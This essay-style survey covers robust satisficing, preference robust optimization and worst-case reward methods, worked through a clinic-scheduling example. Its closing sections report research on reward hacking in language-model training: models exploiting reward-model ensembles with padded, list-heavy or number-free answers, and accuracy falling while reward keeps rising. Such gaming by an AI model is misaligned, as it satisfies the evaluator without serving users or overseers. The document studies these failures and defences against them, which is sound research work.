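Fragility is thus the smallest penalty per unit of distance that keeps this average at or above the target. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, note that the derivation needs fewer assumptions than its counterpart because there is no limit on distance to convert into a penalty. They also prove that the smallest fragility can't exceed L, the most that the utility changes per unit of distance, because an option that reaches the target under the nominal model loses at most L points for each unit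 of distance between that model and the truth.

*The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find, for a given radius, a target at which both rules pick the same option. It also restates a guarantee from Long and colleagues. For every distance *r*, the chance that the chosen option falls short of the target by more than *kr* is at most the chance that the true distribution lies further than *r* from the data. The user therefore doesn't have to choose *r*. But with or without a target, the second probability shrinks slowly when many quantities are uncertain.

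A fixed tolerance also has a lasting cost. Suppose an agent minimizes losses and accepts an average loss 10 percent above the lowest in its data. Li, Xu and Zhan's bounds then allow its true loss to remain up to 10 percent above the minimum even with unlimited data. Sim and colleagues suggest a target that tightens as data accumulate,

*t* = *Z* − χσ/√*n*,

where *Z* is the best average utility in the data, σ the standard deviation of that option's utility and χ a number expressing the desired confidence. With *Z* = 70, σ = 10 and χ = 2, the target is 68 after 100 days and 69.8 after 10,000.

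Lowering the target increases robustness at a predictable rate if the agent can mix its options and utility is concave in the mixture. Setting the target halfway between *Z* and the maximin score at least halves the smallest fragility, because an even mixture of the most promising option and the maximin option has only half the first option's exposure to error.

### Every distribution, but a weaker promise

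Sniedovich's main objection to info-gap was that an option's robustness ignores everything beyond the first failure. Fragility takes those outcomes into account, because the inequality has to hold for every distribution. Suppose the clinic that expects 20 walk-ins never gets more than 60. The lean timetable falls below the target by 2 points for each patient above 25 and by 1 point for each patient below 15. The timetable with the extra nurse falls below it by 1 point for each patient below 17. The lean timetable's worst case is 60 walk-ins, where it is 70 points short at a distance of 40, so its fragility is 1.75. The worst case for the timetable with the extra nurse is zero walk-ins, where it is 17 points short at a distance of 20, so its fragility is 0.85. Info-gap preferred the lean timetable, but this rule chooses the one with the extra nurse.

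The rule covers every distribution, but its guarantee weakens as the error grows. C's guarantee is 48 if V1 is right, 44 if half the weight has moved, and 40 if all of it has. For the lean timetable on a day with 60 walk-ins, the guarantee is 48 − 70 = −22. Some weakening is unavoidable when large errors make every option worse, since a constant guarantee would be maximin again. But the rule measures all errors from the nominal model and allows larger shortfalls farther from it. If the nominal model is little better than a guess, there is no justification for allowing them.

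The distance measure can also change which timetable the rule picks. Suppose an analyst who finds V2 far-fetched treats moving weight to V2 as ten times as far as moving the same weight to V3. At a target of 48, the rule still picks C. At a target of 51.3, A's fragility is 251.3/10 = 25.1 and B's is 31.3, so the rule picks A, the timetable that is disastrous for patients' health.

### Portfolios, wine and insulin

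Long and colleagues tested their rule on an investment portfolio and on a network lot-sizing problem, which involves deciding how much stock to hold at several locations before demand is known. On new data, the rule's solutions did better by various measures than those of a model optimized on past data.

Sim and colleagues' wine study shows where such gains come from. An investor predicts the prices of 27 Bordeaux vintages from their age and the weather in the year they were made. In each of 100 trials, the researchers held back five vintages, fitted the model to the other 22, and drew purchase costs at random between 30 and 60 percent of the price. Maximizing predicted revenue puts the whole budget into one wine, which in one trial brought in 2.17 times the money spent. In the same trial, robust satisficing with a target of 60 percent of the best predicted revenue split the budget equally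 among five wines and brought in 2.25 times the money spent. Across the trials, targets between 80 and 100 percent generally improved on maximizing. Distributionally robust optimization also improved on it for radii up to 0.5, but the useful range of radii differs from problem to problem.

The regression behind these predictions can be wrong, so Sim and colleagues add a second step. The agent first finds the smallest fragility achievable for its target. It then sets a lower *guarding target* and considers only options whose fragility with respect to that lower target is no greater than that minimum. Among those, it picks the option least sensitive to errors in the regression. With the original target at the best predicted revenue and the guarding target at 90 percent of it, expected returns were more than 2 percent higher than under plain maximization, and their standard deviation was 13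 percent lower. This is a worthwhile reduction in risk along with a small gain in return, though the results come from one small dataset with invented costs.

*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) presents RoBOS, an algorithm for agents that have to learn how good their options are while using them. In each round, the agent receives a nominal distribution over circumstances, which may differ from the true one. For each option and circumstance, it computes an optimistic estimate of the reward, the upper end of a confidence interval. It then picks the option with the lowest fragility according to these estimates, observes a noisy reward and updates its model. The optimistic estimates lead it to try options it knows little about.

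Saday and colleagues measure their algorithm's performance over T rounds in two ways. *Lenient regret* adds up the shortfalls below the target *t*. *Robust satisficing regret* adds up the shortfalls below *t* − *k*·*d*, where *k* is the smallest achievable fragility in that round and *d* is the shift, meaning the distance between the nominal and true distributions. They prove that, with high probability, robust satisficing regret grows no faster than about γ√T, where γ measures how much T observations can reveal about the reward function. For very smooth reward functions this is roughly √T, so the average regret per round approaches zero however large the shifts are. The bound on lenient regret has an extra term proportional to the sum of the shifts. The first result is weaker than it sounds, because a large shift lowers the benchmark. If the shifts stay the same size, the agent may miss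 its actual target in every round.

In a synthetic test, RoBOS found the only option that reached the target under the true distribution. Distributionally robust optimization also found it when given the exact size of the shift, but chose other options when its radius was a third of that size or three times as large. A second test simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, who choose an insulin dose after estimating how much carbohydrate they have eaten. The target was a blood glucose level within 10 mg/dl of 112.5. Distributionally robust optimization could do better when given the exact size of the patients' errors, but RoBOS did better when that size was over- or underestimated. A target suits this application well because doctors already work with a safe range of glucose levels, whereas a range of plausible distributions for miscounted carbohydrates is hard to specify.

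Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, adapt the rule to forecasts from any model, including one whose workings nobody can inspect. They replace the distance between distributions with a *conformal score*, which measures how far the actual value lies from the forecast. The option must satisfy

u(*a*, *z*) ≥ *t* − *k* · score(*z*, forecast) for every possible *z*.

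Past forecast scores can be used to estimate how large the error is likely to be. If they indicate a 90 percent chance that the next score will be at most 5, an option with *k* = 2 has at most a 10 percent chance of falling short of the target by more than 10 points. This requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Under further conditions, Zhao and colleagues prove that the smallest fragility equals the guaranteed value an agent would lose if the radius of the matching robust problem grew by one unit.

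In a test on filling a knapsack with divisible goods, their framework achieved 23.2 to 97.7 percent more utility than two other robust methods. It did slightly worse than an agent that simply trusted the forecasts, so much of that margin reflects how much utility the other methods gave up. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Long and Lu, 2026) applies robust satisficing to a seller who doesn't know the distribution of what buyers are willing to pay.

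In the wine and insulin studies, the researchers judged the results by the same quantity they had told the agent to pursue. The tests therefore provide evidence about robustness to wrong forecasts and distributions, but not to a wrong goal.

### Simon's case for satisficing

Herbert Simon originally described satisficing, in 1955, as a way to search, which had little to do with distances between distributions. Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound. The shopper looks at one apple at a time and buys the first that qualifies, because a slightly better apple isn't worth hours of searching. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, which Saday and colleagues quote, Simon contrasted finding the optimum for a simplified world with "finding satisfactory solutions for a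 more realistic world".

Simple rules can also beat complicated ones even when search takes no time or effort, because they are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Sim and colleagues cite a 2009 finding that a standard method of balancing a portfolio's return against its variance needed more than 3,000 months of data to outperform an equal split across assets. They also cite a survey of 74 executive MBA students in which over 90 percent reported that their companies set a profit target for every accounting period. Such targets are convenient inputs for a decision rule, but the survey doesn't show that companies are right to use them.

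*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) argues that good enough is often a sound standard. Most decisions involve probabilities that nobody can meaningfully specify, and an agent that claims to maximize expected utility then may be deceiving itself. The agent should decide what outcome would be good enough and choose the option that produces such an outcome under the widest set of circumstances. Unlike Simon's argument for satisficing, this applies even to an agent with unlimited time and every option available to it.

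The agent still maximizes something, namely robustness. Sniedovich's page *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* correctly points out that a satisficing problem can be rewritten as an optimization problem, so the important choice is which quantity to optimize and which only has to be acceptable. The question is then whether robustness is the right thing to maximize.

### RAND's Robust Decision Making

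Policy analysts have used a version of this standard for over twenty years. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed *Robust Decision Making* around 2000 for choices under deep uncertainty. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) illustrate it with a 2000 study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked when governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology.

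Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population whose energy decisions affect the economy and the climate, and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. They limited the uncertain parameters to plausible values, such as 0 to 0.1 for the sensitivity of economic growth to energy costs. They had far too many combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 to represent them. They then varied the five parameters that mattered most and computed each policy's regret in every resulting future. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technologies brought increasing returns to scale or people learned about them by adopting them. The last step in such an analysis is to search the full range for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and use these to design better policies.

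Lempert and colleagues sometimes present the method as a way to explore a problem instead of a rule for solving it. But they also recommend robust strategies, which have small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts can apply this criterion to probability distributions instead of single futures.

The main argument for this standard is that the best option under one's best guess may be catastrophic under other distributions that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue for it over maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's rule. Suppose two tax policies do equally well if markets work as textbooks assume and equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better in between. Both rules depend only on the extreme distributions, so they rank the policies equally, whereas a robust satisficer would choose the one that is acceptable under more distributions.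 This second argument doesn't support Long and colleagues' rule, because an option's fragility also depends on a single distribution, the one with the largest shortfall per unit of distance.

### What "more distributions" means

There are infinitely many distributions, so an agent needs a way to measure sets of them before it can say that one option is acceptable under more distributions than another. Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is that such a measure looks like a probability. Martin Starr's *domain criterion* of 1966, which Lempert cites as an inspiration, explicitly assigns equal probability to every distribution. But as Savage pointed out, probabilities over probabilities can be averaged into ordinary ones. If the clinic gives equal weight to an epidemiologist who puts the chance of an outbreak at 5 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent, its overall probability of an outbreak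 is 22.5 percent. It could then maximize expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply on behalf of robust satisficing that a measure over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is true. On one view of incomplete evidence, the right response is a whole set of distributions, none of which is the single correct one. A measure of how much of the set supports an option is then not a probability that the option is good. They admit that this reply fits badly with RAND's talk of "unknown" probabilities, which implies that a correct distribution exists. The reply also fails if the agent counts futures instead of distributions, since exactly one future will happen.

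Even where the reply succeeds, somebody has to choose the measure. Suppose one timetable is acceptable if the chance of an outbreak is below 24 percent and another if it is above. If the clinic spreads its weight evenly over chances from 5 to 40 percent, the first timetable is acceptable under 54 percent of the distributions. If it spreads the weight evenly over the corresponding odds instead, the figure is 43 percent, so the second timetable ranks higher. The evidence gives no reason to prefer chances to odds. Long and colleagues' rule uses a distance instead of a measure, and the choice of distance can be just as decisive.

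### Satisfactory or optimal?

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is that a concern for robustness doesn't by itself lead to satisficing. Starr's criterion picks the option that is *optimal* under the most distributions, so it is robust without settling for good enough.

They answer with an analogy to elections in which each distribution is a voter. Starr's criterion resembles plurality voting, where each voter picks one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where voters can choose every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mixed climate policy and 40 percent prefer a tax. If the mixed policy is listed in two versions, its supporters may split evenly, with 30 percent for each, and the tax wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve the other. Vote splitting is a serious problem for decision rules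 because anyone who lists the options can divide one policy into as many versions as they like.

Approval voting avoids this problem only if a voter's standard of acceptability doesn't depend on which candidates are running. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject RAND's usual standard of small regret, which depends on the available options, in favour of a fixed threshold. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, so a catastrophe isn't merely a result much worse than the best available.

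Their argument also counts against setting the target in Long and colleagues' rule as a percentage of the best achievable score, which is common. Suppose the clinic sets it at 70 percent. With all four timetables available, the best count is 100, so the target is 70 and the rule picks B. If the clinic removes A, which the rule had not picked, the best count falls to 70, the target falls to 49, and the rule picks C. Minimax regret also switched from B to C when A was removed. The clinic can avoid this reversal by setting a target that doesn't depend on which timetables are available.

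The philosopher Michael Slote defended a stronger form of satisficing, in which any satisfactory option is permissible even when the agent knows of a better one that requires no extra sacrifice. At a target of 38, a timetable worth 38 on all three measures would tie with C, even though C is better on every measure. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this by requiring robustness while allowing other criteria, such as ruling out options that are worse in every respect.

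They acknowledge that the election analogy shows at most that approval voting is better than plurality voting. Some other voting methods don't need a threshold, and if one of these is better than approval voting, the case for combining robustness with satisficing fails. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to their defence.

### A heuristic or a standard of rightness

Thorstad instead treats methods for deep uncertainty as heuristics for institutions, meaning practical procedures for reaching decisions rather than standards for which decision is right. One of Thorstad's examples is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan a century of flood defences for London. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions, yet a wall that was too low would let the city flood and one that was too high would waste billions of pounds.

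Thorstad finds that these methods have four features of heuristics. They ignore some relevant information. They draw only some of the conclusions their information allows, as when an info-gap analysis doesn't compute how bad a failure would be. They combine searching for options with choosing between them, and they direct much of the user's attention to building the model.

On this interpretation, expected utility may be the correct standard for judging an institution's decisions, yet calculating it may be a poor way to make them. A detailed Bayesian model is expensive and may fit sparse data too closely, and reputable consultants may refuse to build one. Thorstad answers the complaint that these methods are only maximin under another name by arguing that their novelty lies largely in what happens before the final choice. That is a good defence of RAND's method, but it doesn't help Long and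 colleagues' rule, which starts from a finished model.

However, a heuristic needs a record of success. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that these methods are too recent for anyone to have observed how decisions made with them turn out over the long run. If there were good evidence about what works over such periods, the uncertainty wouldn't be so deep. The wine and insulin tests provide the right kind of evidence for short-term problems with quick feedback, but RAND developed its method for different problems.

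### Different measures of value

Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret across many futures "using different value measures". Mogensen and Thorstad set aside the condition about value measures to concentrate on uncertainty about facts, but for the clinic that condition matters most.

Suppose V1, V2 and V3 each have one vote. If each vote goes to the timetable with the highest score, A wins with two of the three votes. Under approval voting, suppose a timetable gets a vote for each scale on which it scores at least 48. A again gets two votes, B and C get one each, and D gets none. This method counts A's −200 for health as one missing vote, the same as C's 45. With a threshold of 40 instead, C gets all three votes and wins. A single threshold also assumes that a score of 48 means the same thing on all three scales.

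Fragility does distinguish −200 from 45, so Long and colleagues' rule picks C even at a target of 48. This works only because V2 is among the possibilities. If the software measures fragility over states of the world alone, timetable A again looks perfect, with a fragility of 0 at any target up to 100.

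## Taking the worst case over possible utility functions

Under the rules for deep uncertainty, the clinic avoided timetable A only when somebody had put V2 on the list of possible utility functions. Operations researchers can draw up such a list from evidence, using a method called *preference robust optimization*. The analyst collects facts about a person's preferences, keeps every utility function that fits them, and picks the option with the highest worst-case score across those functions.

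### Building the set from a person's choices

Armbruster and Delage gave the standard formulation in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. If option *a* pays a random sum of money X(*a*), the agent chooses *a* to maximize

min E[*u*(X(*a*))], with the minimum over all *u* in U,

where U is the ambiguity set of utility functions. The probabilities are fixed, so the adversary can change only the utilities.

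Two kinds of condition define U. If the person prefers one lottery to another, every function in U must give the preferred lottery at least as high an expected utility as the other. The analyst may also know something about the function's shape. For example, if the person is risk-averse, every function in U must be concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Suppose an adviser has to choose for a saver between a sure $40,000 and a coin toss between $10,000 and $90,000. The adviser sets the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100,000 at 1, and knows only that the saver likes money and is risk-averse. The worst utility function that fits is a straight line, which gives the sure sum 0.40 and the coin toss 0.50, so the adviser picks the coin toss. The saver then says they would take a sure $30,000 over a coin toss between nothing and $100,000. This means the utility of $30,000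 is at least 0.5, which rules out the straight line. The worst remaining function rises in a straight line to 0.5 at $30,000, then in a flatter one to 1 at $100,000. It gives the sure sum 0.57 and the coin toss 0.55, so the adviser switches to the sure sum, even though infinitely many utility functions still fit what the adviser knows.

A computer can handle such a set because, for concave functions, the worst-case function is a series of straight segments between the amounts that appear in the comparisons and the options. Only the function's values at those amounts are unknown, so finding it is a linear program.

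When the saver has answered few questions, the set is large, and its worst member may be a function that nobody would attribute to them, in which case guarding against it is too cautious. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, treat this excessive caution as the main concern about the method. Their software designs each question to cut across the longest dimension of the remaining set, so that every answer removes a lot of it. It then uses the centre of the remaining set as its best estimate and lets the user limit how far the adversary can move from that centre.

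People also contradict themselves. If a shopper prefers one jacket on Monday and another on Tuesday, no single utility function fits both answers, so the set of functions to consider is empty. In *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the utility function as random and guard against the worst distribution in a set. In a version of their example, a red jacket is worth 0.9 in one mood and 0.4 in the other, while a blue one is always worth 0.5. The blue jacket has the better worst case over moods. But if past purchases show that the first mood occurs at least half the time, the red jacket is worth at least 0.65 on average and becomes the better choice.

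*Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) had already studied which preferences the worst-case rule represents. Suppose a person can rank all lotteries, and the ranking has no sudden jumps and is convex, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than both. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a person to choose as if they scored each lottery by its lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions.

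A later model, *cautious expected utility*, converts each expected utility back into money before taking the minimum:

min *u*⁻¹(E[*u*(X)]), with the minimum over all *u* in U.

A coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth $50 under a utility function that is linear in money and $25 under a square-root function, so its cautious value is the lower figure, $25. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, summarize the model's distinctive axiom, *negative certainty independence*. If someone won't give up a lottery for a sure sum, they also won't prefer the sum's side after both are mixed with a third lottery, because the mixing removes the appeal of certainty.

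### Attitudes to risk and missing values

Most of this work concerns attitudes to risk over money. The functions in U differ in how much more utility they assign to $90,000 than to $40,000, but they all assign more. An option that pays more in every state therefore has higher expected utility under every function in U, however large U is.

Suppose the clinic's software describes each outcome by the number of completed appointments, and takes the worst case over every utility function that increases with that number. These functions are infinite in number and include extreme attitudes to risk, but if A completes 100 appointments in every state, it ranks first under all of them. Asking the managers to choose between 50 appointments for certain and a coin toss between 30 and 80 would show how they feel about risk, but no question that mentions only appointments can show that they care about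 health.

Utility functions with several attributes can represent a missing value once somebody has listed it. In the additive form that Hu and colleagues use, each attribute's score runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and utility is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the clinic lists appointments, health and speed, takes the worst and best timetables on each as the endpoints, and knows nothing about the weights. The adversary then puts all the weight on whichever attribute a timetable does worst on, and the best guarantee is C's score of 0.17. If the managers say that C is better than A, health must have at least a third of the weight, and C's guarantee rises to 0.55. Here preference robust optimization works as intended on a value that the proxy left out, because health was on the list and the managers took A's effects on health into account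 when they judged it.

### The scale of each utility function

Adding 300 to every V2 score changes none of the preferences that V2 represents, so no choice by a health-minded manager could show whether the 300 should be there. But it raises A's health score to 100, which makes A's worst score the 60 it gets for speed. Maximin then switches from C to A, and the clinic goes back to two-minute appointments. Any constant above 240 has this effect.

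Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant causes similar trouble. Wu and Xu discuss a criterion from finance that adds the money a person takes out now to the expected utility of what remains. The functions *u* and 100*u* represent the same preferences, but they lead to different decisions about how much to take out. Wu and Xu fix this by replacing the money taken out with its utility, so both terms have the same units.

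Any rule that compares scores across utility functions needs a common scale. For money, analysts usually set the utility of the lowest sum at 0 and of the highest at 1. This is fairly natural because the lowest sum is the worst outcome and the highest is the best under every function. The clinic's three utility functions don't share a best and worst option, since timetable A is the best for the count and for speed but the worst for health.

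The clinic could rescale each utility function so that the worst timetable scores 0 and the best scores 1, as Nehring's rule does. It could also measure each score in standard deviations from the receptionists' average. The table gives each timetable's worst score under several scales and its greatest regret under two.

| Option | Worst score | Worst score, V2 + 300 | Worst score, 0 to 1 | Worst score, standard deviations | Greatest regret | Greatest regret, V2 ÷ 10 |
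|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −200 | **60** | 0 | −9.9 | 245 | **24.5** |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | −2.0 | **40** | 40 |
| C | **40** | 40 | **0.17** | **−0.1** | 50 | 50 |
| D | 38 | 40 | 0 | −1.0 | 60 | 60 |

Shifting a utility function doesn't change regret, because an extra 300 points raise the chosen timetable and the best available one equally. Rescaling does change regret, and it can change which option minimax regret picks. If the clinic measures health in units ten times as large, A's greatest regret falls to 24.5 and minimax regret picks A. Maximin never picks A after such a rescaling, since a tenth of −200 is still negative, but dividing V3 by ten changes maximin's choice from C to D. On the 0-to-1 scale the two rules are equivalent, because an option's regret is then 1 minus its score.

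Both normalizations remove arbitrary shifts and units, but each requires a value judgement. The 0-to-1 scale assumes that the gap between the best and worst timetable matters equally under every utility, which makes 245 points of health equal to 40 points of speed. It also depends on which timetables are available. If the clinic considers only V2 and V3, maximin on this scale picks D, but it switches to C once A is no longer available. Scaling by standard deviations depends instead on how often the receptionists use each timetable. Their rare use of A produces 97 percent of the variance in health. If they had never used it, A would lie 76 standard deviations below their average rather than 10.

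Cautious expected utility avoids the problem by converting everything into money, which requires an outcome that every function values in the same direction. Comparing timetables with the receptionists' average avoids part of it, because whether a timetable beats that average on health doesn't depend on the zero or the units of V2. Only C beats the average on both health and speed. But if several timetables passed this test, or none did, the clinic would again need a scale to rank them.

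### Rewards that an adversary can change

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the worst case over utilities, called *reward-robust reinforcement learning*. Let λ(*s*, *a*) be the share of its time that the agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with earlier steps counting for more. The agent picks the policy that maximizes

min Σ R(*s*, *a*) · λ(*s*, *a*), with the minimum over all reward functions R in the ambiguity set.

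The effect depends on the set's shape. If each reward may be off by up to *h*, the adversary lowers all of them by *h*. The shares add up to 1, so every policy loses exactly *h* and the agent keeps the policy it already had. If instead the squared errors may add up to at most *h*², the loss is *h* times the square root of Σ λ². This loss is largest when the agent always does the same thing, so a large enough *h* leads it to mix actions. With V1 as the estimate, the clinic's software runs A every day until *h* exceeds 30 and then begins to mix in B. It picks B because B has the second-highest count, and it has no evidence that B is safer.

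Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the problem to objectives that aren't sums of rewards, such as how evenly an agent explores. They prove that their algorithms approach policies whose worst case no small change would improve, although a very different policy might be better. They also show that an ordinary safety constraint is a worst case over utility functions. Suppose the clinic wants as many appointments as possible while keeping average health at 38 or above. An adversary chooses a multiplier ξ ≥ 0 and scores the clinic by

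V1 + ξ · (V2 − 38).

If health falls short, a large ξ makes the score very low, so the software stays within the limit. But the limit applies to an average. The best policy runs B on 119 days out of 120 and A on the other day, because B has two points of health to spare and a single day of A uses them up.

### A softer worst case

A plain average over utility functions can ignore a disaster that has a low weight, and the minimum ignores the weights entirely. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a score that lies between them. It is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier formula, with uncertainty about the reward in place of uncertainty about the state. If *p* gives the agent's weights on the possible values of an option's reward *r*, and β is the adversary's price for changing them to Q, the option's score is

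min over Q of { E_Q[*r*] + β · KL(Q‖*p*) }.

The closed form takes three steps to derive.

1. Let Z = E_*p*[exp(−*r*/β)], and define new weights Q\*(*r*) = *p*(*r*) · exp(−*r*/β)/Z, which shift *p* towards low rewards.
2. Substituting this definition into the KL divergence between Q and Q\* and rearranging shows that, for every Q, E_Q[*r*] + β · KL(Q‖*p*) = β · KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log Z.
3. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore chooses Q\*, and the score is

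−β log E_*p*[exp(−*r*/β)].

When β is very large, exp(−*r*/β) is close to 1 − *r*/β, and the score approaches the mean of *r*. When β is very small, the lowest reward dominates the expectation. If its weight is *p*₀, the score is then close to that reward plus β log(1/*p*₀), which approaches the minimum as β shrinks. In between, the score expands as

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ the average cubed deviation from the mean. Stopping after the second term gives mean-minus-variance, which is exact when *r* is normally distributed.

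For the clinic, suppose V1 has a weight of 0.9, V2 and V3 have 0.05 each, and β is 50.

| Option | Average | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Soft worst case | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **83** | 40 | −53 | −200 |
| B | 66 | **64** | **64** | 20 |
| C | 49 | 49 | 49 | **40** |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 |

A has the highest plain average because its score of −200 under V2 has a weight of 5 percent, which lowers the average by only 10 points. When the adversary scores A, it raises V2's weight from 5 to 95 percent. Under the soft worst case, C ranks highest when β is below about 11, B ranks highest from there to just under 200, and A ranks highest above that.

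Mean-minus-variance also ranks B first here, but it overrates A by 93 points because A's possible rewards are so lopsided. At β = 5 it underrates A instead, with a score of −346, which is lower than A's reward under any of the three utilities. Variance also penalizes rewards for being above the mean. For example, an improved version of C that scores 1,000 for the count and the same as C for health and speed gets −127 at β = 40, which is below the ordinary C's score. The exact formula avoids this problem because raising any reward can only raise the score.

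Hahami and colleagues also derive the formula with the signs reversed, β log E_*p*[exp(*r*/β)], from a Bayesian account of the same training problem. In this version, uncertainty raises an option's score, and A gets 96. They use the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking, which the Bayesian derivation leaves out.

The soft worst case has the same scale problem. Adding 300 to V2 raises A's score to 97 and B's to 68, so A wins again. The shift would not change the ranking by plain average, because every timetable gains the same 15 points. As with a KL set, V2 also needs some weight from the start.

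### Ensembles of reward models

Engineers who train language models usually have a *reward model* rather than a list of rival utility functions. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. The language model may learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. An *ensemble* is a group of several reward models trained for the same job. Engineers combine their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

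The training data fix only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. Each reward model can therefore add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt and fit the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and the median across models are then meaningless, for the same reason that adding 300 to V2 changed the clinic's choice. They fix this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

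The most encouraging results are early ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true utility. They trained five much smaller models, which differed only in their random seeds, on its labels for pairs of answers. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the best (*best-of-n sampling*). As the number of answers grew, the true score never fell under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall under the plain average when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat a single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

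Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensemble. Taking the minimum reward and penalizing variance each reduced the decline in the true score but didn't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum protects the agent as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how often that holds with real human preferences. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by pretraining five networks from scratch and finetuning each one five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 answers,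 their picks differed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

This diversity improved the results. In summarizing Reddit posts with the largest models, the summaries that a single reward model selected beat the original language model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90 percent. The combining rule made little difference. The average was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, contrary to what Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment would suggest.

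The ensembles still failed in ways visible in the outputs. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when trained for quality. When trained for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, which made false statements easier to avoid. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that disagreement within an ensemble reflects uncertainty about close calls but understates it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

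Using models from different developers doesn't remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained to solve school mathematics problems, with the average verdict of four evaluators as its reward. The evaluators were the model itself and three models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment didn't test whether using the minimum of the four verdicts would have delayed this decline.

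Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the combining rules directly. They took five judge models, formed all 31 possible panels, and had each panel choose among up to 32 answers to mathematics problems. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge on average, and it overrated its choices less. With 32 answers per problem, choosing by the average score gave a correct answer on 10.0 percent of the test problems, while the minimum and the variance penalty each gave one on 10.8 percent, a difference well within the noise. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7 percent. The language model that wrote the answers was small, and only 3 percent of its answers were correct, so the rules might differ more with a stronger model. So far, there is better evidence for using several reward models than for taking the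 lowest of their scores.

### Errors that every judge shares

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging helps. If two reward functions give similar scores to the original language model's answers, optimizing either one leads to similar results. Averaging the scores from many training runs brings the result closer to the average over all possible runs, at a rate the paper derives. But if every run scores long answers too high, the average over all possible runs does too, and adding more runs doesn't correct that error.

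Afrin and Shihab calculate how much of the error remains. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

so the panel is only as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7, and no number of judges can be worth more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

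They also connect this to the optimizer's curse. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution and the judges don't share a constant bias, the answer the panel scores highest out of K is overrated by at most √(2*v* log K) on average, where *v* is the variance of the panel's error. For 32 answers and judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 26 points for one judge, 20 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 12 for five independent judges.

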